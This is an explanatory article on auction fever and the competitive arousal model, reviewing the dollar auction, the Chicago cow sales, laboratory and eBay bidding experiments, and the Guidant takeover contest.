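# Auction fever and competitive arousal

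## What auction fever is and how the 2005 study explained it

Auction fever is an emotional state that leads bidders to depart from the plan or maximum price they chose before the bidding began. Psychologists have explained it in several ways, and some economists doubt that it exists. The best-known explanation is in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making* (Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005), which attributes auction fever to competitive arousal, an adrenaline-laden state that a contest can produce. On this view, aroused bidders judge less carefully and care more about beating the other bidders.

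### The dollar auction

Murnighan, one of the three researchers on the 2005 study, had seen an extreme case in his own classroom. *A Very Extreme Case of the Dollar Auction* (Murnighan, 2002) describes how he sold a $20 bill to a class of executive MBA students. The two highest bidders both had to pay their bids, but only the highest bidder got the bill. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) recounts the bidding, which opened at $1 and rose a dollar at a time, with many people joining in. At $18 only two bidders remained. One bid $19, the other bid $20, and the first hesitated before offering $21. The auction ended at $2,000, leaving the winner with a $1,980 loss and the second-highest bidder owing $1,950.

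The economist Martin Shubik had published this game in 1971 with a one-dollar prize, hence its name, the dollar auction. It is a special case of the all-pay auction, a contest in which losers also pay what they bid. The game traps people by giving each bidder a reason to keep raising. When the bids for a $20 prize stand at $20 and $19, the bidder behind loses $19 by stopping but only $1 by winning at $21. Raising therefore saves $18 if the rival gives up. But the rival now faces a loss of $20 by stopping and $2 by winning at $22, and so has the same $18 reason to continue.

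That $18 stays the same as the bids grow. Suppose the prize is worth V and each bid must exceed the last by d. To retake the lead, the trailing bidder must add 2d to their own previous bid, and they gain V if the rival then quits. In that case, raising leaves them V − 2d better off than stopping, however much they have already bid. Two people can do this arithmetic correctly and still keep raising indefinitely if each expects the other to quit next. Their error is in that expectation, or in having entered at all.

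In his class, though, Murnighan gradually raised the increment, which was $50 by the time the bidding reached $1,200. With d at $50, V − 2d is −$80, because the bidder behind had to add $100 to win $20. The eventual winner, who had bid $1,900 and faced a bid of $1,950, would lose $1,900 by stopping and $1,980 by winning at $2,000. The game's incentives can explain the early bidding but not the last $800 of increases.

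Both bidders explained their behavior in emotional terms. "My ego took over and my competitive juices began to flow," wrote the winner, who admitted going well past a self-imposed limit. The loser recalled being too stressed to think clearly and being concerned with winning and not giving up. The case is weaker evidence than these statements suggest. Hafenbrädl and Woike point out in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* that the pair did not have to pay the full amount and may have guessed this while bidding. The auction was also the second in that class, after a $20 bill had sold for $54 in the first, and it took place in front of a crowd of classmates.

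Researchers usually classify the dollar auction as escalation of commitment, which means continuing a costly course because of what one has already put into it. That description fits a bidder who thinks "I can't stop now, I've put in $1,200", but not one who reasons from V − 2d, which ignores past bids. The two look the same from outside. The pattern also appears outside classrooms, in commercial penny auctions, where every bid costs a fee whether or not it wins and the bidders together often pay far more than the prize is worth. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* covers more than 2,000 such auctions for plain cash, in which average revenue was 204 per cent of the prize's face value.

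Most auctions that people associate with auction fever lack this trap. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, and only that bidder pays. Suppose a bidder values a lamp at $100 and a rival has just bid $100. Stopping costs the bidder nothing, while raising to $105 loses $5 unless the rival bids higher. Raising can't leave the bidder better off here, since there is no money from earlier bids to recover.

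Hafenbrädl and Woike compared the two formats with Swiss students bidding in groups of four for 10 Swiss francs. In the dollar auction, the top bid passed 10 francs in six of seven groups, and the winners lost 4.64 francs on average. In the ascending auction, which used the same screen and running clock, only two participants overbid, one by half a franc and the other by a quarter. Live rivals and a countdown were not enough to make people overpay by much for money, whose value is clear. If bidders in ordinary auctions do exceed their limits, something other than the dollar auction's payment rule must be the cause, and it probably requires an item whose value is uncertain or depends on how much the bidder wants it.

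### Overbidding, and what it is measured against

"Overbidding" has at least three meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is often quoted as evidence for another. Ku's working paper defines it as bidding above the limit the bidder set in advance. This definition is the closest to the idea of auction fever, but this kind of overbidding is also the hardest to observe, because only the bidder knows the limit.

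Other researchers use a price available elsewhere as the benchmark. Lee and Malmendier (2007), in *The Bidder's Curse*, compared auction prices for a board game with a fixed price for the same game on the same web page, and found that 42 per cent of the auctions ended higher. Adam, Ku and Lux (2019), in *Auction Fever*, cite a similar study of eBay as proof that the phenomenon exists. In that study, 41.1 per cent of auctions for Amazon gift certificates closed above face value. Those buyers certainly paid too much, but they were not necessarily excited, since a calm person who never looked at the fixed price would have done the same.

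Experimental economists tend to measure overbidding against the bid that theory predicts. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid, bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. *An Externality-Robust Auction* reports that bids averaged significantly more than that, as in earlier experiments, and notes that spite towards other bidders is one of the proposed explanations. Bids in such an auction can be secret and simultaneous, with no heated exchange.

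A bid can be too high by one of these benchmarks but not by the other. If an item sells in shops for $80, a bidder with a $50 limit who pays $60 has overbid by the first benchmark but paid less than the shop price. A bidder with a $100 limit could pay $90 for the same item, which is within the limit but $10 more than it costs in shops.

The winner's curse can also be confused with auction fever. It occurs when an item's value is uncertain and roughly the same for everyone, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. Thaler (1988) illustrated it with a jar of coins auctioned to a class. Suppose the coins are worth $10, and five students estimate them at $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14. If each cautiously bids 80 per cent of their estimate, the average bid is only $8, but the winner pays $11.20 and loses $1.20. All five students stay calm and within their limits. The winner loses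 money by failing to allow for the fact that winning suggests having guessed too high.

The winner's curse and competitive arousal should also depend differently on the number of bidders. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson found that the curse grows with uncertainty about the value and with the number of bidders, because the highest guess tends to be more extreme when there are more guesses. Competitive arousal should grow as the number of bidders falls to two.

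### The Chicago cows

The data behind the 2005 model began with some 300 fibreglass cows exhibited on Chicago's streets in the summer of 1999. Local patrons had commissioned artists to decorate them, paying between $3,000 and $11,000 per cow depending on the artist's renown, according to American City & County's *Chicago gets a little bovine intervention*. After the exhibition, the organisers auctioned 140 of the cows for charity, some over the internet and some live. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Animal Sculptures* reports that Sotheby's ran the live sale in a downtown theatre and that 2,000 people bought $20 tickets to attend. Ku gives the sale prices.

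| | Internet auction | Live auction |
|---|---|---|
| Cows sold | 75 | 65 |
| Average estimate by the auctioneers | $3,217 | $4,081 |
| Average final price | $18,051 | $32,300 |
| Highest price | $65,000 | $110,000 |

The average cow sold for more than five times its estimate online and almost eight times its estimate in the theatre. Multiplying the average prices by the number of cows sold gives a total of about $3.45 million, which is close to the $3.5 million for charity reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *More city dwellers have herd of art*.

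These prices do not show auction fever, because an auctioneer's estimate is neither a bidder's limit nor one of the three benchmarks above. The estimates may also have been low. They averaged little more than the lowest price patrons had paid to have a cow made, before months on the street made the cows locally famous. Low estimates cannot fully explain the results, since the average live price was still nearly three times the most that any patron had paid. But the sales were for charity, so each bid was part purchase and part gift. Someone who would pay $5,000 for a painted cow and gladly give $25,000 to a good cause could bid $30,000 without losing control.

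The gap between the live and online results may not be due to the watching crowd alone, because the cows were not randomly assigned to the two sales. The live lots had higher estimates, and the people in the theatre had bought tickets to be there. The live sale may also have moved faster, which would mix the effect of an audience with that of time pressure.

### Three models of passing a limit

Malhotra and Murnighan therefore asked about limits. In a 2000 manuscript, which Ku summarises, they compared three models of the cow bidders' behaviour. Each model makes a different prediction about when a bidder will exceed a stated limit.

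In the rational choice model, bidders never exceed the true maximum they are willing to pay, but they may have good reason to exceed a limit they named earlier, because other people's bids carry information. If a dozen informed buyers are still bidding at $5,000, the item is probably worth more than the bidder had thought, and raising the limit is sensible. Bidders should therefore raise their limits when many others are still bidding. In the escalation model, the more time bidders have put into the auction when they reach their limit, the more likely they are to exceed it. The sunk cost in an ascending auction is time and effort, since a losing bid costs nothing. The competitive arousal model predicts that bidders will exceed their limits near the end, when rivalry among the few remaining bidders is strongest.

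The cow bidders were more likely to exceed their limits late in the auction and when few people were still bidding. Malhotra and Murnighan found considerable support for competitive arousal, some for escalation, and little for rational choice. Ku reports the direction of these results but not their size.

Bidders exceeded their limits mostly late in the auction, when few rivals remained. This fits competitive arousal, but an ascending auction would produce much of the same pattern anyway. A bidder can exceed a limit only once the price has reached it, and prices are highest at the end, when most people have dropped out. Even if bidders exceeded their limits at random, they would tend to do so late and in small groups. Bidders have also invested the most time by the end, so the escalation model predicts nearly the same timing as the arousal model. Researchers can use the data to distinguish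 the two models only if people joined the bidding at different points.

Another problem is that the limits were self-reported. Someone who names $5,000 may mean about $5,000, or more if the bidding gets interesting, in which case paying $6,000 breaks no real commitment. A defender of the rational choice model can therefore always reply that the stated limit was not the true one. Malhotra and Murnighan also argued against escalation on the grounds that it is a theory about thinking and auction fever is plainly emotional, but this assumes part of what the study was meant to find out.

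### From rivalry, time pressure and an audience to a higher bid

The model's main addition was a mechanism. In Ku's diagram of it, three features of a live auction raise arousal: rivalry with the other bidders, onlookers, and time pressure that mounts as the sale goes on. Arousal means bodily and mental activation, which researchers measure by heart activity or by asking people how they feel. It makes people fall back on habitual responses and weigh their options less well, so they keep bidding. A 2008 article in Harvard Business Review applied the same three causes to business decisions.

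Research outside auctions supported the separate links. In 1924 the psychologist Floyd Allport described rivalry as "a kind of mild anger", and studies of athletes found that competition raised their heart rates and anxiety. People also deliberate less under time pressure. In one experiment on risky gambles, participants short of time were more likely to repeat their strategy from the previous trial. For the last link, from arousal to poor decisions, Ku cites experiments in which aroused participants offered more for lottery tickets and less for insurance.

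The claim about audiences rests on social facilitation, the finding that the presence of other people changes how well a person performs. Observers tend to improve performance on well-practised tasks and worsen it on new or complicated ones. To explain both effects, the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that the presence of others raises arousal, which strengthens the dominant response, the one a person is already most likely to give (Seitchik, 2016, *Social Facilitation*). That response is usually correct for an expert and wrong for a beginner. Later experiments found similar effects when the audience took an interest in the performance or was presented as expert, which made participants anxious about being judged.

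Ku applied Zajonc's account to bidders in two steps. For experienced bidders, bidding is the dominant, well-learned response, so arousal makes them do more of it. Novices are too aroused to think the situation through, and they also keep bidding. The theory therefore predicts the same behaviour from everybody, and no difference between experts and beginners could count against it. Zajonc's account also does not say that bidding is the dominant response. A dealer who has spent twenty years dropping out at a set price has practised stopping, so a crowd should make that dealer stop more reliably.

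Impaired judgement alone also doesn't explain why people overbid. Ku and colleagues wrote that arousal can "impair calm, careful decision-making", but a bidder who isn't thinking clearly could as easily quit too early as too late. Bidders stay in too long because they want to beat the others, apart from wanting the item. *The desire to win* (Malhotra, 2010) later made that motive the centre of the model.

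Malhotra and Murnighan also hypothesized how the causes would combine over time. They expected competition alone to distort decisions somewhat throughout an auction, and slightly more towards the close. The effect of time pressure would start small and grow exponentially as the deadline neared, and the two together would distort decisions most. They considered time pressure the stronger cause, based on theory and an analogy with negotiations, where offers and concessions cluster in the last minutes. They had not measured these patterns in the cow data.

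The 2005 study supplemented its survey evidence on rivalry with a laboratory experiment. According to Scientific American's *Meeting Your Match*, participants imagined bidding for a one-of-a-kind item after agreeing to pay no more than $150. Some were told that eight other bidders remained in the final round, and others that only one did. All then learned that a competitor had bid $150 and had to decide whether to go higher. Those facing a single rival reported much more excitement and anxiety, and were far more likely to exceed their limit.

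This design removes the worst problem with the cow auctions. Price, limit and stage of the auction were the same for everyone, so the small number of rivals could not be a by-product of a high price. The result also runs against the rational choice model as Malhotra and Murnighan framed it, which predicts that people would be more willing to exceed their limits with eight rivals left than with one, because more rivals are better evidence of the item's value. But a calm bidder might have behaved as the participants did, because a bid of $155 has a fair chance of winning against one rival and would almost certainly fail against eight. Someone willing to go slightly over their limit would therefore do so only against one rival. Participants facing one rival also reported more excitement, but this does not show whether excitement or the better chance of winning drove their choice, because a better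 chance of winning is exciting too. The participants were also only imagining the item and the money, and the researchers had set their limit.

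## Experiments on rivalry, time pressure and arousal

The imagined auction with a $150 limit could not show whether people bid again because they were excited or because one rival is easier to beat than eight. In later experiments, people bid real money, and some experimenters recorded bidders' motives or heartbeats during the auction. The results support parts of the 2005 model but differ on which feeling raises bids, and in one case on whether arousal raises them at all.

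### The desire to win

Malhotra first asked people about their motives while they were bidding in online auctions. He was studying the desire to win even when winning is costly and brings no strategic advantage. Bidders felt this desire more strongly when they faced both head-to-head rivalry and time pressure.

A survey like this can't show that the situation caused the motive, because people who badly want to win are also the most likely to still be bidding in the last minutes against one remaining opponent. Malhotra therefore ran a field experiment in which he varied the wording of the email alerts that tell bidders they have been outbid, so that only some drew attention to competitive motives. The competitive wording triggered additional bids, but again only when rivalry and time pressure coincided. This is better evidence that the motive affects bidding, because Malhotra controlled the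 wording. It provides little evidence about arousal, since a reminder that a rival has taken the lead could also prompt a calm bidder to bid again.

Malhotra then tested for mediation in a laboratory study, which means estimating how much of one thing's effect on another passes through an intermediate step. He found that the desire to win mediated the effect of rivalry and time pressure on overbidding. Mediation tests have a weakness that also affects the heart-rate experiments below. The experimenter controls rivalry and time pressure but only measures the intermediate step, so anything that raises both the desire to win and the bid, such as liking the item more, can make it look as if the desire to win caused the higher bid.

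### Heart rates in a clock auction

In 2015, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany reported an experiment testing whether arousal affects bids. Each of 240 students took part in 15 clock auctions, in which the price rises automatically and bidders choose only when to drop out. Each student faced two opponents. The prize was a sum of money that a computer drew at random after the auction, between 46 and 95 units of 20 euro cents each. All the bidders therefore knew that the prize was worth 70.5 units on average, and none had better information than the others.

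The price started at 25 units and rose by one unit every half second for some students and every five seconds for others. Each student knew whether they were bidding against other students or against computers. The computers repeated bids that students had made in earlier sessions, so that the two kinds of opponent would bid alike.

The researchers averaged each bidder's heart rate over the last 15 seconds before that bidder left the auction. This average was 3.4 per cent above the resting rate with the fast clock and 1.4 per cent below it with the slow one. It was about two percentage points higher against people than against computers. The fast clock raised heart rates about equally against both kinds of opponent, but it raised bids by a large amount only against people.

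| Average price in units | Slow clock | Fast clock |
|---|---|---|
| Losing bidders' drop-out price, human opponents | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Losing bidders' drop-out price, computer opponents | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| Final price, human opponents | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| Final price, computer opponents | 68.1 | 68.7 |

Slow reactions probably do not explain why students left later with the fast clock. A student who reacts a second late with that clock leaves two units higher, but this would also apply to students facing computers, and they did not leave later with the fast clock than with the slow one.

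Against human opponents, the fast clock raised heart rate by 5.8 percentage points, and each additional point was associated with a drop-out price 0.127 units higher. Multiplying these figures gives a mediated effect of about 0.74 units, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.76. The fast clock's total effect was 4.85 units, so arousal accounts for roughly a sixth of it. When the researchers controlled for stable differences between bidders, the association between heart rate and price shrank by more than half but remained statistically significant. Against computer opponents, heart rate had no detectable relation to bids.

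Most of the effect of time pressure on bids therefore did not come through changes that the heart monitors measured. The slow auctions may have been as boring as they were calm. At five seconds a step, the price took more than three minutes to reach the point where bidders usually dropped out, compared with about 22 seconds in the fast auctions. Students bidding against people made unusually low bids in the last few slow auctions, which widened the gap with the fast auctions.

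Nobody asked these students to set a limit beforehand, so the experiment could not test whether they exceeded one, which is the kind of overbidding closest to auction fever. Even with human rivals and a fast clock, the average winner paid 70.5 units for a prize worth 70.5 on average. That is high for students who a separate test found mostly disliked risk, but it is not a loss. The experiment shows that a fast contest with people raises bids, but not that it makes bidders abandon their plans.

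A second Karlsruhe experiment, with 216 students and only human opponents, measured arousal with questionnaires instead of heart monitors. Bidders now had to click to stay in, so a slow reaction could not keep them in by mistake. The price rose by five units either every five seconds or at intervals of at least 25 seconds, and some bidders saw each other's nicknames and cartoon portraits. On an 11-point scale, average arousal was 7.1 with the faster clock and 4.8 with the slower one. The faster clock made students 6.5 percentage points more likely to bid above the prize's average value, and arousal accounted for 5.3 of those points.

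This may be weaker support than it looks, because the arousal questions also asked whether bidding against the others was fun and whether the student had felt competitive. A high score could therefore reflect enjoyment of the contest as well as bodily activation. Students who wanted to win more bid higher, but neither the faster clock nor the nicknames and portraits changed the desire to win. This conflicts with Malhotra's finding that rivalry and time pressure affect bidding through the desire to win. Students bidding for a random sum of money may have had less reason to care about winning than people who had chosen their own auction and item.

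### Arousal from outside the auction

To show that arousal causes higher bids, experimenters have to raise arousal without also changing the auction. Adam and colleagues did this in three experiments by exciting people beforehand with something other than the auction. All three used sealed bids for a jar of coins. Each person made one secret offer, on the understanding that the highest bidder would pay that offer and receive the money in the jar. Nobody could rebid, so repeated bidding could not excite them.

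In the first experiment, students matched strings of symbols for ten minutes. Those in the high-arousal group had seven seconds per answer, lost points for mistakes, competed for cash prizes and listened to energetic music. The others had an easier task, twice as long for each answer and soothing spa music. Among the 118 students with usable heart recordings, the high-arousal group was more aroused and bid about half a standard deviation more. Winning bids were also higher, by €0.46 for a jar holding €2.37 and by €0.96 for one holding €11.85, but with only 48 groups of three bidders this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

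The symbol task was itself a competition, so it may have made students competitive as well as aroused. To avoid this, Adam and colleagues had students in the second experiment write an essay against their own opinion on tuition fees. Some had to write it, while others were politely asked and agreed. Agreeing to argue against one's own view produces cognitive dissonance, an uncomfortable tension that earlier researchers had linked to higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal. Among 145 students, those who had agreed bid €1.98 on average for the jar, which held €2.37, while those who had no choice bid €1.62. Winners among those who had agreed paid €2.75, 38 cents more than the jar held, while winners among those who had no choice paid €2.38.

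That gap is hard to attribute to rivalry, but the role of arousal is inferred, because Adam and colleagues did not measure it in this experiment. They also excluded five students who refused to write the essay. All five were in the group with a choice, so that group lost its least compliant members.

The third experiment, run online, tested whether bidders notice the influence of arousal. Participants looked at either exciting pictures, such as a shark and a roller coaster, or dull ones, such as pebbles and stationery, with matching music. The 235 people in the final sample then bid for a jar containing 82 pence, which they saw in a picture. Adam and colleagues told them the auction was real, but nobody could win it. The excited group bid 90 pence on average and the calm group 81. Nobody mentioned their emotions or the pictures when asked what had affected their bids, and both groups rated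 the picture task as having very little influence.

Adam and colleagues conclude that bidders are unaware of the effect, which would make it hard to guard against. But bids in this experiment varied so widely that the nine-pence difference was only about one standard error. It became statistically significant after an adjustment for happiness, which the exciting pictures had lowered. If the pictures moved bids by only a few pence, participants who said the pictures made little difference were roughly right.

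The three experiments together are the best evidence that arousal itself can raise bids. They are weaker evidence for *competitive* arousal, since an unpleasant essay seems to raise bids too. Adam and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Aroused people may think less carefully, or they may mistake their excitement for interest in the item, in which case arousal could have the same effect in a shop.

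One experiment instead linked arousal to lower bids. In *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions*, Teubner, Adam and Riordan (2015) had 120 students make sealed bids in 30 auctions each, against either people or computers that repeated people's bids. In auctions that students had a realistic chance of winning, their heart rates before bidding were 3.9 per cent above resting against people and 1.8 per cent above against computers. The more aroused students bid less against people, though the correlation was weak (−0.21), and there was no correlation against computers. Whether the opponents were human had no significant effect on bids until the researchers added arousal to the analysis.

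Teubner and colleagues had predicted this because they treated arousal as a taste for risk. Their students knew what the prize was worth to them. Someone who values a prize at 90 and bids 60 rather than 70 makes a larger profit if they win but is less likely to win, so the low bid is riskier. In a clock auction for a prize of unknown value, staying in is riskier, and with a jar of coins, bidding high is. On this reading, arousal makes bidders take more risk, and the rules of the auction determine whether that raises or lowers their bids. This fits the results from both the coin jars and the clock auctions. It fits the 2005 model less well, because someone whose excitement made them desperate to beat other people should bid more in every format.

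### Human and machine opponents

If rivalry is felt opposition to a particular person, it should fade when the opponent is a machine. The clock auctions suggest that it does. *Cost-benefit analysis*, a paper on how people and animals value things they compete for, summarises similar evidence from sealed-bid experiments by van den Bos and colleagues. People bid close to rationally against computers, but showed signs of the winner's curse against other people. This is hard to explain if the curse is purely a failure of calculation, because a person who can't do the calculation should do no better against a computer.

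Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc (2019), in *Bidding Frenzy*, studied how the speed of a rival's response to a bid affects bidders. According to Brown (2018), in *Intensity of bidding drives desire to win and willingness to pay*, they invited people to what they described as a live, campus-wide online auction, but the opponent was a program that replied at different speeds. Faster replies made the auction feel more competitive, which increased people's desire to win and, in turn, the amount they would pay. The effect disappeared when participants knew that software set the speed.

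Their participants did not come to think the product was worth more or cost more in shops, which counts against the rational choice explanation that a keen rival raises bids by revealing information about value. But other findings fit the arousal model poorly. Time pressure without fast replies did not produce the frenzy, although Malhotra and Murnighan had considered it the stronger cause and the Karlsruhe students responded to it. The effect of fast replies also held whether people faced one other bidder or many, whereas the model predicts that rivalry is strongest when few remain. The causal chain that Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc traced includes perceived competition and the desire to win, but no separate step for bodily arousal.

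These experiments compared human opponents with computers, but people can think of a computer opponent in different ways. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, varied both the opponent and its description. They recruited 1,395 people in Britain, who played 30 rounds of an all-pay auction in pairs for a prize of 100 points. Participants read that they faced a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, an AI trained to play optimally, simply "an AI", or "an opponent". Some descriptions said that the opponent was equally likely to be either of two types. The real opponent was a person or one of two AI programs, and always fitted the description. Because the same type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, the researchers could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of how the opponent played.

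When bidders faced a human opponent and had no information about them, the median closing price was 56.2 points. Reading that the opponent was or might be human raised it by 6.7 points, or 6.7 per cent of the prize (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3). Reading that the opponent might be an optimising machine lowered it by 8.8 points (1.8 to 15.8). The plain "AI" label and the imitating AI made no detectable difference. The description of how a machine plays matters, and a machine opponent is evidently not calming in itself.

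Players could raise the price even when they already held the highest bid. People who read that their rival might be human did so more often, but they were no more likely to respond when they fell behind. The dollar auction's trap gives the trailing bidder a reason to continue, so it cannot explain these extra bids by the leader. Players may have made them out of competitive feeling, or in a calm attempt to look determined. Looking determined could frighten off a person but would seem pointless against a machine built to play optimally.

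Ferraz and Houf did not measure arousal, so their experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. They did find that the descriptions did not change how quickly people responded. It is also unclear whether participants believed the descriptions. After the last round, 61 per cent of those who had been told, correctly, that their opponent was human guessed that it was an AI. The researchers asked only at the end, so these participants may have believed the description at first and doubted it later.

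Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions to whole sessions on different dates, so other differences between the sessions could have affected the results. Players also couldn't lose money. A negative balance only meant no bonus, so someone far below zero could keep raising their bids at little real cost.

### Old rivals and onlookers

Opponents in most laboratory experiments are strangers who will never meet again, but *Pyrrhic victories* describes an auction experiment set in the long-standing rivalry between two universities, Stanford and Berkeley. Participants in that setting bid higher, relative to the optimal bid, than a control group did. With about 40 people, the difference was significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on the usual two-tailed test. Both groups learned to bid closer to the optimum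 over the session, at similar rates.

The audience is the least tested of the model's three causes. None of the experiments described here varied whether anyone was watching. Ku treated rivalry and onlookers as parts of a single factor, "competition", and predicted their joint effect on arousal and bids, so a test of her prediction would not show what the onlookers contributed. The closest laboratory evidence comes from the second Karlsruhe experiment, in which nicknames and portraits made students see the other bidders more as competitors, raised reported arousal by 0.8 points on the 11-point scale and raised final prices by 0.8 units, or about 15 euro cents. But the nicknames and portraits identified rival bidders, so the experiment did not test the effect of onlookers with nothing to win.

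## Other explanations, large stakes and proposed remedies

Arousal can raise bids in a laboratory, but it may not be why people overpay in real auctions. Buyers also pay too much when they overlook a cheaper offer or overestimate an item's value, and they can make either mistake while calm.

### Inattention on eBay

Lee and Malmendier studied eBay auctions of Cashflow 101, a board game meant to teach people about their finances. From February to September 2004, two retailers sold new copies on eBay for $129.95, later $139.95, and their offers appeared in the same search results as the auctions. Of the 167 auctions, 42 per cent ended above the retailers' price, 27 per cent ended more than $10 above it, and 16 per cent ended more than $20 above it. The retailers had much better reputations than the average auction seller, and some of the auctioned games were used or incomplete, so the buyers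 were not paying more for better quality or a safer seller. In a broader sample of more than 1,900 auctions, from electronics to sports equipment, 48 per cent ended above a fixed price for the same item.

A rational bidder might occasionally pay more than the fixed price, for instance out of fear that the retailers would sell out. But such a bidder would pass up a certain purchase only for the chance of a bargain, so auctions should be cheaper on average. Instead, the average auction cost $2.69 more than the fixed price with shipping included.

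Only 17 per cent of bidders ever went above the fixed price. But an eBay winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so two such bidders are enough to push the final price above that level. As a rough calculation, if each of eight bidders has a 17 per cent chance of being willing to exceed the fixed price, at least two will be willing in 41 per cent of auctions. Auction prices therefore make overbidding look far more common among bidders than it is, whatever causes it.

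Lee and Malmendier favour inattention as the cause because bidding depended on how far apart listings were on the screen, which should not affect excitement about a rival. When an auction's price was just above the fixed price, each additional row between the auction and the nearest fixed-price offer multiplied the odds that the auction would receive a bid by 1.4 to 2. The effect appeared only in people's first bids in an auction, which suggests that they notice the cheaper offer at first and forget it later. eBay's outbid message contained a link for raising the bid but none to the other listings.

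Lee and Malmendier found less support for the alternatives. If people overpaid because they had become attached to an item or felt committed by the time they had put in, they should have been bidding for longer than other winners, but they had joined slightly later, 1.27 days before the end compared with 1.52. Lee and Malmendier also simulated auctions in which some bidders got up to $10 worth of pleasure from winning. Those bidders never went more than $10 above the fixed price, whereas about one real auction in six ended more than $20 above it. Greater pleasure in winning would fit the data, but assuming enough of it could explain almost any price.

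The screen evidence shows that people failed to compare prices, but not why they stopped. Someone upset at being outbid might also forget the other listings, so arousal could be one cause of inattention. The slow pace of these auctions counts against this, since only 3 per cent of bids came in the last five minutes. However, in a separate survey of 216 eBay buyers, 42 per cent said they had sometimes paid more than they originally planned, and about half of those had regretted it. This is closer to Ku's definition of auction fever than anything in the price data, although some of these buyers may have had good reasons for changing their minds.

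Jones (2011), in *Bidding fever in eBay auctions of Amazon.com gift certificates*, studied auctions in which many certificates sold for more than face value. These auctions are a cleaner test in one respect, because a $50 certificate is worth about $50 to everyone, so neither personal taste nor the winner's curse can explain a bid of $55. The face value is also part of the item itself, so it is harder to overlook than a retailer's offer a few rows away. But some buyers may have ignored shipping charges, and a buyer whose money was in a form Amazon did not accept could sensibly have paid a small premium.

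### Does auction fever fade as stakes rise?

McCarter and Winn (2013), in *When the Economics of a Decision Matters More than the Psychology*, argue that auction fever is less dangerous when more money is involved, contrary to what one might expect if it is a loss of control. They start from the theory of rational irrationality, which holds that people indulge their irrational impulses more when they lose little by doing so. In records of ascending auctions of animal art and eBay gift cards, overbidding became rarer and smaller as bidders' willingness to pay rose.

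Part of this could be automatic where the benchmark is the bidder's own willingness to pay. A high limit is harder to exceed than a low one because the price reaches it less often. The gift cards are better evidence because their benchmark is the same for everyone.

McCarter and Winn then ran two laboratory experiments. In one, winners made up only 15.2 per cent of the people who overbid, and the others paid nothing because somebody else bid higher. They took this as a sign that people catch auction fever when overbidding costs them nothing. But each auction has only one winner, who would be about 15 per cent of the participants anyway in a group of six or seven. The figure is striking only if the groups were smaller.

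Their other experiment compared ascending auctions with penny auctions, where losers pay too. The rate of auction fever was 33 per cent in the ascending auctions and 12.7 per cent in the penny auctions. Within the penny auctions, however, people were more likely to exceed their initial spending limit when they valued the item more. McCarter and Winn explain that one more bid is then cheap relative to the prize. On this account, the cost of the next bid restrains people, but it can restrain them less when the prize is valuable.

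Making losers pay does not always discourage overbidding, since it increased overbidding in the dollar auctions run by Hafenbrädl and Woike. But the two teams measured overbidding differently, one against the bidder's own limit and the other against the value of the prize.

The published version, *The Rational Irrationality of Auction Fever* (2019), reports the same decline for Amazon gift cards, consumer products on eBay and laboratory items. Lee and Malmendier had found no such pattern in their broader sample. Computer hardware at around $150 rarely sold for too much, but exercise machines at around $200 did in 56 per cent of auctions. Even if McCarter and Winn are right about gift cards and household goods, those stakes are far smaller than in a company takeover. The animal art in their earlier version probably sold for more, given the prices of the Chicago cows, but still for far less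 than billions. Executives also bid mostly with other people's money, so a high price need not mean a large personal stake.

### The contest for Guidant

The 2008 Harvard Business Review article by Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan applied competitive arousal to stakes of that size. Its main case was the contest for Guidant, an American maker of pacemakers and defibrillators. Tully reconstructs the contest in the Fortune article *The (second) worst deal ever*. Johnson & Johnson agreed in December 2004 to buy Guidant for $25.4 billion. Guidant then had to recall or issue warnings about a series of faulty heart devices, and Johnson & Johnson cut its price to $21.5 billion. Boston Scientific, a smaller rival, then entered the bidding.

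| Date | Bidder | Offer per share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Johnson & Johnson | $76 (agreed) |
| November 2005 | Johnson & Johnson | $63 (agreed after the recalls) |
| 8 January 2006 | Boston Scientific | $72 |
| 11 January 2006 | Johnson & Johnson | $68 |
| 12 January 2006 | Boston Scientific | $73 |
| Shortly afterwards | Johnson & Johnson | $71 |
| 17 January 2006 | Boston Scientific | $80 |

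Boston Scientific's last offer for Guidant was worth about $27 billion, and Johnson & Johnson did not outbid it. By September, Boston Scientific's shares had fallen 46 per cent since it announced its bid, a loss of $18 billion, and Guidant's business was making no profit.

All the conditions for competitive arousal were present. Only two bidders remained, the offers came within days of each other, and investors and the press were watching. The companies had also been feuding since the 1990s. "After that it was all-out warfare," Boston Scientific's chairman, Pete Nicholas, had said of an earlier round of lawsuits. Boston Scientific raised its offer twice while it was already the higher bidder.

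Guidant's board kept endorsing the lower offer partly because it feared that competition regulators would delay a sale to Boston Scientific, although its behavior looks like fever. A former director told Tully that the board also wanted to keep Boston Scientific bidding for as long as possible. The jump to $80 was also deliberate. Boston Scientific's finance director, Larry Best, proposed it at a Sunday meeting as a bid that would end the contest, then persuaded a partner, Abbott Laboratories, to finance most of the increase. A large jump can be a sensible way to discourage a rival, but this one came with a promise to complete the purchase even if more of Guidant's products failed.

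Johnson & Johnson faced the same rivalry, deadlines and audience, but it stopped bidding. Its managers told the board that even the most optimistic profit projections could not justify more than $71 a share. The three causes in the model are therefore not enough to make a company overbid. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because losing was easier for Johnson & Johnson. It was far more diversified, and it received a $705 million fee when the deal collapsed, or about $2 for each Guidant share.

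The winner's curse explains at least as much as competitive arousal does. Nobody knew what Guidant was worth after the recalls, and the bidder with the more optimistic forecast won. Boston Scientific's chief executive considered the faults "manageable", and the company predicted double-digit growth in the market for heart devices that year. At least 13 stock analysts also approved of the deal and set an average target of $36 for shares that later fell to $15. The analysts were not bidding against anyone, so if they made the same mistake, competition was not necessary to cause it.

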